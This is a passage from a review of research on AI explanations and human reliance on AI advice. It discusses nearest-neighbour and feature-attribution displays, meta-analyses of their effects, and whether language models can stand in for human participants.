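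The warning worked partly because the models made mistakes on their own training data, misclassifying a quarter of the neighbours that people saw. A more flexible model can fit its training data almost perfectly, so it would classify the neighbours correctly even when its prediction for the new case was wrong. Developers could avoid this by drawing the neighbours from cases the model had not trained on.

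The warning may also be less reliable than it looks. There were no false alarms in 130 decisions, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 2%, or higher if several participants judged the same cases. If the rate were 2.3% and the AI were right 80% of the time, a pair of wrong neighbours would mean a 76% chance that the AI is wrong, which is still enough to justify overriding it on a yes/no question.

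People needed little insight to use such a warning. On income, anyone who accepted the AI's answer except when both neighbours were wrong would have scored 75%, compared with the participants' 71%. A computer could apply this rule to flag suspicious cases. Copying the neighbours' true outcomes would have scored only 63% on income and 60% on biographies.

The researchers deliberately included extra errors so that they could study overreliance. On cases set aside for testing, the models were right 80.8% of the time on income and 75.4% on biographies. If people's accuracy on right and wrong predictions stayed the same, their overall accuracy at these rates would be:

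| | Income | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 81% | 75% |
| People with no AI | 67% | 63% |
| People with prediction and attribution | 73% | 73% |
| People with prediction and neighbours | 81% | 76% |

Neighbours still lead to better decisions than attributions, but the complementary performance almost disappears. People who saw attributions with the AI's prediction would now clearly do better than people with no AI, so the finding that attributions didn't improve decisions depends on how often the AI was wrong.

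### What the comparison leaves open

When the AI was wrong about income, people were right 18% of the time with attributions and 38% with neighbours. The study had no advice-only condition, so the difference could mean either that neighbours helped people resist errors or that attributions did harm.

The comparison with unaided answers has other problems. People judged each case first alone and then with the AI, so some of the gain could come from a second attempt. They also thought aloud only in the second round, and explaining their reasons may have made them try harder. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that people might engage less with explanations when they aren't thinking aloud, especially when little is at stake. These problems affect both formats, so they matter less when comparing neighbours with attributions, unless neighbours benefit more from careful thought.

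In both the pilot and main studies, participants often didn't recognise the repeated cases. This makes it less likely that they were just defending their earlier answers, but it also means that some answers probably changed because participants were inconsistent, not because of the AI.

The participants were also unusual, since 19 of the 26 either used machine learning often or considered themselves experts. Someone who trains models for a living will readily see why errors on similar cases matter, but a loan officer might need to be told. The researchers found no significant effect of background, but with so few people they could have detected only a large one.

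Chen and colleagues expect neighbours to be especially helpful to people who know little about a task, because spotting an unreliable AI takes less knowledge than the other two routes. As evidence, they report that the five people with the lowest unaided scores improved from 43.8% to 52.5% with neighbours. But that gain of 8.7 points is slightly smaller than the average of 10 or 11. People picked for their low scores also tend to do better the next time, whatever help they get.

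### What the examples disclosed in different studies

Other studies found less benefit from examples, and Chen and colleagues suggest that the choice of examples could explain why. They point out that Wang and Yin used only examples that the model had classified correctly, one from the class it predicted for the case being judged and one from another class. Such examples can never show that the AI makes mistakes on similar cases. They may also be less similar to the case being judged, which makes it harder to find problems with the prediction by comparing features.

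The same reasoning applies to the bird study by Casolin and colleagues, who showed as many neighbours as Chen's study did but without labels.

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, also modelled their examples on Chen's. In their experiment, 288 people judged loan applications with advice from an AI that was again right in five of eight cases. Cau and Spano describe showing participants the AI's predictions for three neighbours, but not the true outcomes.

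| Study | Examples | What they revealed about the AI's record | Was there an advice-only group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Two nearest neighbours | Whether it was right about each | No |
| Wang and Yin | One from the predicted class, one from another | No errors, because the AI was right about both | Yes |
| Casolin and colleagues | Two nearest pictures | Nothing | Yes |
| Cau and Spano | Three nearest loan applications | Its predictions, but not whether they were right | Yes |

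Chen's study was the only one whose examples could show people that the AI had failed on similar cases, and the only one in which examples clearly looked better than the alternatives. The changes in people's answers also fit this account. Compared with attributions, Chen's examples made people less willing to switch to the AI's answer and more likely to keep their own, while Casolin's unlabelled examples had the opposite effect.

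Some of the disagreement may come from the comparison groups, since neighbours could be better than attributions and still no better than plain advice.

The studies also differ in their tasks, participants and procedures, so disclosure is only a possible explanation. Cau and Spano's result is a particularly weak test of it. Everyone judged the same eight loans, and the AI's three mistakes were plausible. Averaged over all groups, including people who never saw the AI's answers, participants' judgements matched 77% of its wrong answers and 69% of its right ones. Everyone who had the AI's help also saw its confidence, which may already have given them much of the information the neighbours could add. Chen's participants didn't have a confidence score, and some asked for one.

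The counterfactuals in Cau and Spano's experiment looked almost the same on screen as the examples but may have worked better. The coefficients from a follow-up analysis imply that counterfactuals multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 2.4 when the AI was wrong and barely changed them when it was right. The comparison seems to be with people who had no AI. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups that saw the AI's advice, so this is not yet evidence that counterfactuals improve on advice alone.

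Examples can be useful for reasons other than disclosing errors. In the picture studies, neighbours sometimes helped because people could see that they didn't match. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) compares ordinary nearest neighbours with a method that favours examples sharing meaningful features with the case and belonging to a consistent class. People who saw the guided examples rated wrong classifications as less correct (a mean of 2.49, against 2.83 with ordinary neighbours) and rated right ones about the same (4.33 against 4.35). They also decided faster. Choosing better neighbours can therefore help people spot errors, at least as measured by their ratings.

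Researchers could test the disclosure account by telling one group that the AI had been wrong about the two most similar past cases, without showing those cases. If this helped as much as Chen's full display, the benefit would come from knowing the AI's record. Adding the same statement to feature attributions could then help people just as much.

### How closely people read explanations

Chen's participants had a researcher listening to them. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) found by accident, in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, that people working alone may barely look at an explanation. Their study asked 283 people to predict whether university students would drop out, first without help and then with an AI that was right in 11 of 15 cases. One group saw only the AI's suggestion. The other three also saw feature importance, one as highlights in the data table, one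 as a bar chart and one as text.

In 45% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion and explanation. The researchers hid an instruction inside one explanation to check whether people were reading, and 87% missed it. However, that explanation accompanied the easiest case, in which the AI agreed with everyone's first answer. In general, people spent about half as long on their final decision when the AI agreed with them.

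This raises a doubt about Chen's result on income, where neighbours did better only when people had first agreed with the AI. Spillner and colleagues found that people look least in those cases. Their participants almost never changed an answer that the AI shared, so in ordinary use people could easily miss a warning beside a shared mistake. This may affect neighbours more than attributions, because some of Chen's participants found neighbours less intuitive. Eleven people preferred attributions and 10 preferred neighbours, but seven of the 11 who preferred attributions were more accurate with neighbours.

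Longer reading doesn't guarantee better judgement either. Spillner's participants took about three times as long with bar charts, and four times as long with text, as people who saw no explanation, partly because text takes longer to read. Both formats made people more likely to switch to the AI's answer. Text didn't help people with no experience of AI tell good advice from bad. Those who saw it switched in 77% of the cases where the AI was right and they were wrong, and in 73% of the cases where the AI was wrong and they were right.

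### Need for cognition

People who enjoy effortful thinking might get more out of a demanding format. Psychologists call this trait need for cognition and measure it with a short questionnaire. Cau and Spano found that among the people who saw explanations of loan decisions, those with a high need for cognition were no more accurate than the rest (p = 0.78).

*The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (Cau and Spano, 2025) reanalysed 242 people's decisions about loans and job applicants. Some had seen attributions for the individual case, and others had seen rules or a summary of the model's general behaviour. When the AI was right, attributions made people more likely to accept its advice (p = 0.03).

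When the AI was wrong and had low confidence, the effect of explanation format depended on a person's need for cognition. Among people with a low need for cognition, 11% accepted the wrong advice with attributions and 28% with the other formats. Among people with a high need for cognition, 24% accepted it with attributions and 17% with the other formats. The pattern comes from 133 decisions divided among four groups, and the interaction is only just significant (p = 0.041). The percentages also don't match the published regression table, which shows the same reversal but implies rates between about 60% and 80% for job applicants. It would be premature to choose an explanation format for someone based on their need for cognition.

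*Graphionale* (2026) compares presenting a language model's reasons as a graph with presenting them as text. Graphs reduced overreliance more among people with a higher need for cognition, but also increased their underreliance more. Need for cognition did not significantly change the effect of graphs on appropriate trust, so the graphs seem mainly to have made these people more sceptical.

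## Pooled analyses and simulated participants

Many of the experiments described so far were too small to detect a modest benefit from an explanation. A meta-analysis can sometimes detect one by combining experiments and giving more weight to more precise results.

### What explanations add on average

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 experiments from 27 articles. Each experiment gave different kinds of help to different people and scored their decisions as right or wrong. The think-aloud study by Chen, Liao and colleagues doesn't qualify because each participant worked without AI and with both explanation formats.

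Haag measured effects in standard deviations, dividing the difference in average accuracy between two groups by how much accuracy varies from person to person. People with advice and an explanation were 0.52 standard deviations more accurate than people with no AI, but only 0.09 more accurate than people who saw the advice alone, so most of the benefit comes from the advice. In several of these experiments, individual accuracy has a standard deviation of roughly 10 percentage points, which would make the gains about five points and one point.

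Results varied a lot between experiments. Sampling error explains only about 14% of the variation in the comparisons with no AI and about half in the comparisons with advice alone. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that, compared with advice alone, the true effects of most displays lie between about −0.3 and 0.5. Five of the 68 comparisons account for much of this spread. Without them, the average is 0.10 and sampling error explains 85% of the variation.

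Even the small average gain may be an overestimate. Haag rated each experiment's risk of bias, for example from unclear randomisation or from excluding participants afterwards. The average gain over advice alone was 0.05 in low-risk experiments (p = 0.38) and 0.28 in high-risk ones. Leaving out the four high-risk experiments lowers the overall average to 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15.

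The advice-only groups also differed in whether they saw the AI's confidence. For the income study by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, Haag took the advice-only group from one experiment and the explanation group from another, so participants were not randomly assigned to see an explanation or not.

An earlier analysis gives nearly the same average with much less certainty. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, found only nine suitable articles. Explained advice beat advice alone by 0.07, which was not significant (p = 0.53). They estimated that the true effect in a new experiment could range from −0.59 to 0.74.

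Haag's analysis includes eight of the nine articles in Schemmer and colleagues' analysis, so the agreement between the two is not independent confirmation. Schemmer and colleagues also counted confidence scores as explanations. Two of their 11 comparisons with advice alone tested only a confidence score, and one of these carried more weight than any other comparison.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is broader, covering AI help with or without explanations. Its often-quoted figure of 370 is the number of effect sizes, not studies. These come from 106 experiments in 74 papers, and an experiment with several groups or measures contributes several effect sizes.

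| Analysis | What people with AI help were compared with | Amount of evidence | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haag | No AI | 4,589 participants | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Haag | Advice alone | 7,706 participants | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Schemmer and colleagues | No AI | 5,083 participants | 0.59 | 0.39 to 0.79 |
| Schemmer and colleagues | Advice alone | 999 participants | 0.07 | −0.15 to 0.30 |
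| Vaccaro and colleagues | No AI | 370 effect sizes | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | The person or the AI alone, whichever was better | 370 effect sizes | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |

The last row means that, on average, people with AI help fell short of complementary performance.

Converting results to standard deviations does not make different experiments fully comparable. In the analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, a gain of six percentage points in judging fatty meals equals 0.50 standard deviations, while a gain of five points from rules about insulin equals 0.59, because individual scores varied less on the insulin task.

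### Does the format matter?

Haag also tested explanation format as a moderator, meaning a feature of the experiments that might account for differences in their results. These are the average gains over advice alone:

| Format | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactuals and rules | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

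The three formats did not differ significantly (p = 0.49). Only attribution has an interval that excludes zero, but its interval is also by far the narrowest, so this does not show that attribution is the best format.

The data are too imprecise to support Haag's conclusion that explanation format does not systematically affect performance. If we treat the averages as independent, attribution is ahead of counterfactuals and rules by 0.13, give or take about 0.25. A real difference of 0.3 would fit these results, and that is three times the average benefit of having an explanation at all.

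The categories are also broad. Haag grouped rules with counterfactuals, so the −0.02 combines the anchors that Alufaisan and colleagues tested with displays that showed how a prediction would change. The figure for examples includes Nguyen and colleagues' experiments on everyday objects and on dogs, where neighbours seemed to have opposite effects, so averaging the two describes neither result.

Vaccaro and colleagues asked more simply whether results differed when people saw any kind of explanation. They found no significant difference and suggest that researchers pay less attention to explanations. But their analysis largely compares experiments that included explanations with other experiments that didn't, and it measures both against either unaided people or whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Haag's direct comparison of explained advice with advice alone is better evidence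 of what explanations add.

The same team has since found the opposite for generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to search for papers and extract the results, which produced 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People's gains over working alone were larger when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002).

This doesn't show that the explanations caused the larger gains, because experiments with them may also have used better AI or different participants. Crowdworkers, for example, benefited less from AI than other people did. The researchers warn that such features overlap across studies, and they did not correct for the number of features they tested. They also excluded experiments with simple predictive models, so the finding has little bearing on SHAP scores or neighbours shown beside a loan prediction.

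### Why average accuracy cannot settle the question

All of these averages measure performance, mostly accuracy, which combines an explanation's effects on correct and incorrect advice. Suppose that, in a yes/no task, the AI is right 75% of the time and people who see only its advice accept 70% of correct advice and 40% of incorrect advice. One display changes these rates to 75% and 55%, and another changes them to 65% and 25%. In each case the two changes cancel out, so accuracy stays the same and a meta-analysis would record an effect of zero. But d′ falls from 0.78 to 0.55 with the first display and rises to 1.06 with the second.

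Two experiments in Haag's collection look like real cases of this. Jakubik and colleagues tested explanations of loan predictions, including one that Haag classes as counterfactual. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the displays, but people who saw the counterfactual display tended to rely on the AI, especially when it was wrong. Reingold and colleagues tested highlights on hotel reviews. Accuracy again did not differ significantly, but people relied less on wrong predictions when the highlights included evidence against the AI's answer than when the highlights included only evidence for it.

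The kinds of errors people make can also change while overall accuracy stays almost the same. Schemmer and colleagues describe an experiment by Carton and colleagues in which people judged whether online comments were toxic. Highlighting the toxic passages left accuracy almost unchanged, but people wrongly flagged fewer harmless comments and missed more toxic ones, which would be worse for a moderator who mainly wants to catch abuse.

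Pooling causes a further problem when researchers test different formats under different conditions. Suppose that, compared with advice alone, attributions make people accept 10 points more of both correct and incorrect advice, while examples make them accept 10 points more of the correct advice and no more of the incorrect advice. Examples are then better whatever the AI's accuracy. But suppose that researchers have mostly tested attributions with accurate AI and examples with inaccurate AI:

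| | Gain from attributions | Gain from examples | Experiments on attributions | Experiments on examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI right 90% of the time | 8 points | 9 points | 9 | 1 |
| AI right 50% of the time | 0 points | 5 points | 1 | 9 |
| Average over all ten experiments | 7.2 points | 5.4 points | | |

Attributions have higher pooled averages, although examples do better in both rows. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. The AI's accuracy is one possible cause. Attributions could also look better because researchers tested them on easier tasks, or because the examples in the pool lacked true outcomes.

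Comparing formats only within experiments that tested both would avoid the reversal, but it would leave far fewer results to pool. The pooled results would also still measure accuracy, not how well people discriminate between correct and incorrect advice. To pool effects on discrimination, researchers would need each group's acceptance rates for correct and incorrect advice, including those of the group without explanations, but many papers don't publish them.

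### Language models in place of people

New experiments could fill some of these gaps, but recruiting people is slow and expensive. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, tested whether language models that also accept images can stand in for human participants. They adapted five published experiments on explanations and ran them on 14 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemma and Qwen. They then checked whether each model ranked the explanations as people had.

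To test appropriate reliance with simulated participants, the researchers used the census income task from the think-aloud study by Chen, Liao and colleagues. The original cases were not available, so they trained a new classifier and chose cases on which its accuracy roughly matched that of the AI in the human study. They prompted the language model to pretend to be a participant with some technical knowledge of machine learning. The prompt included five profiles with their true income labels, followed by a new profile to judge.

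Each model judged 416 profiles under three conditions:

- The profile with no AI prediction.
- The profile with the classifier's prediction and LIME scores written out as numbers.
- The profile with the classifier's prediction and the two nearest neighbours, including their true labels and the classifier's predictions for them.

Kenny and colleagues then compared the order of the three accuracy scores with the human order, in which neighbours came first, no AI second and attributions third. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which for three conditions without ties is

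ρ = 1 − (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ 4

A score of 1 means a model's order was the same as the human order, and −1 means it was the reverse. Four models scored 1, nine scored 0.5, and one scored 0.87 because two of its conditions tied. The average was 0.67.

A correlation of 0.5 means that the model swapped two adjacent conditions in the ranking, but it doesn't show which two. Swapping attributions and no AI hardly matters, because people's scores in those conditions were only half a point apart, whereas ranking no AI ahead of neighbours misses the main finding of the human study.

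A random order of three conditions would give a positive correlation half the time, so a positive result from one model is weak evidence. Positive results from all 14 models are stronger evidence, but they are not independent, because the models answered the same kinds of prompts about similar profiles and probably learned from much of the same text.

Kenny and colleagues also adapted the biography task, but the models were so accurate without help that explanations could improve their accuracy very little. The researchers treat the income task as their main test of reliance.

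### Counterfactual against causal explanations

A second experiment compared counterfactual and causal explanations, but it tested how well they teach rather than their effect on reliance. In the human version, by Warren and colleagues, people learned how factors such as drinking affect blood alcohol and then made predictions about new cases. Those who had studied counterfactuals were right 63.6% of the time, compared with 61.4% for those who had studied causal explanations and 59.0% for those who had studied neither.

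Language models may have already learned the standard formula for blood alcohol, so Kenny and colleagues invented a task with five unnamed features. Every prompt contained five labelled cases. The causal version added to each case a sentence naming one feature as part of the reason for its label. The counterfactual version added an altered copy of each case with the opposite label. The researchers then tested each model on 300 new questions in each condition.

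Eight of the 14 models reproduced the human order exactly, and 13 had a positive correlation. However, the counterfactual prompt contained ten labelled cases and the other two contained five. The models may have done better with the counterfactual prompt because it gave them more data. A control prompt with five extra ordinary cases would have tested this.

The models were also never given advice to accept or reject, so even perfect agreement would only suggest that counterfactuals are good for teaching people a task. It could not show that a loan officer who sees a counterfactual beside a prediction will be better at spotting errors.

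### What agreement with people would justify

Kenny and colleagues explain why a model can rank displays correctly even if its scores are wrong. Let μ₁ and μ₂ be people's average scores with two displays, and let ε₁ and ε₂ be the amounts by which the model's scores differ from them. The model is certain to give the right order if

|ε₁ − ε₂| < |μ₁ − μ₂|

Suppose people score 71% with neighbours and 61% with no AI, and the model scores 8 points too high with neighbours and 14 points too high with no AI. The model's scores are then 79% and 75%, which are in the right order because its errors differ by six points, less than the ten-point gap between the human scores. If people had scored only one point higher with neighbours than with no AI, the same errors would have reversed the order.

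The results fit this account. Across 26 pairs of conditions from four of the experiments, more models reproduced the human order when the human scores were further apart (ρ = 0.54). These pairs share conditions, so the correlation is only a rough guide.

Comparisons with advice alone are therefore hard to simulate correctly. Haag found an average benefit from explanations of about one percentage point, so a model's errors for advice alone and for advice with explanations would have to match to within about a point to guarantee the right order. Running the model more often makes its ranking more stable but doesn't make it more like a human one. With 100 responses, the models recovered 93.4% of their own final orderings on average, and with 300 they recovered 96.7%.

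Kenny and colleagues recommend using simulations to complement existing measures and shortlist explanations for testing with people. That seems reasonable when the displays are very different and a wrong ranking would only waste a pilot study. A simulation might also show that a display contains no usable information, in which case people are unlikely to benefit from it either.

The income results don't justify choosing neighbour explanations for a loan officer. None of the prompts showed the prediction without an explanation, and Kenny and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison with no AI combines the effects of advice and explanation. The agreement score uses only overall accuracy, so a model could match the human ranking while accepting and rejecting quite different advice. The models also gave no answer before seeing the advice, so RAIR and RSR can't be calculated.

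Neighbours may help a language model for reasons that don't apply to people. The two neighbours add two labelled profiles to the five already in the prompt, and a model may learn from them as extra training examples. The census data are also public, so some of the answers may have been in a model's training data. Kenny and colleagues argue that this would raise scores equally in every condition and leave the ranking unchanged. But a model that has memorised an answer gains less from advice, which would shrink the differences between displays.

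It would be easy to add a prompt with only the prediction and to ask for an answer before the advice appears. The bird experiment by Casolin and colleagues would then be a demanding test of the language models, because it had an advice-only group and reported RAIR and RSR for every display. Its participants kept fewer of their own correct answers when they saw examples. If the models did the same, there would be some reason to trust their results on discrimination as well as accuracy.

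Such a test would still have to account for how closely people read explanations. The prompt gives the model every neighbour's true label, whereas Spillner and colleagues' participants often barely looked at the explanation. A simulation could show that a warning helps a reader who takes it in, but people at work might still miss it.
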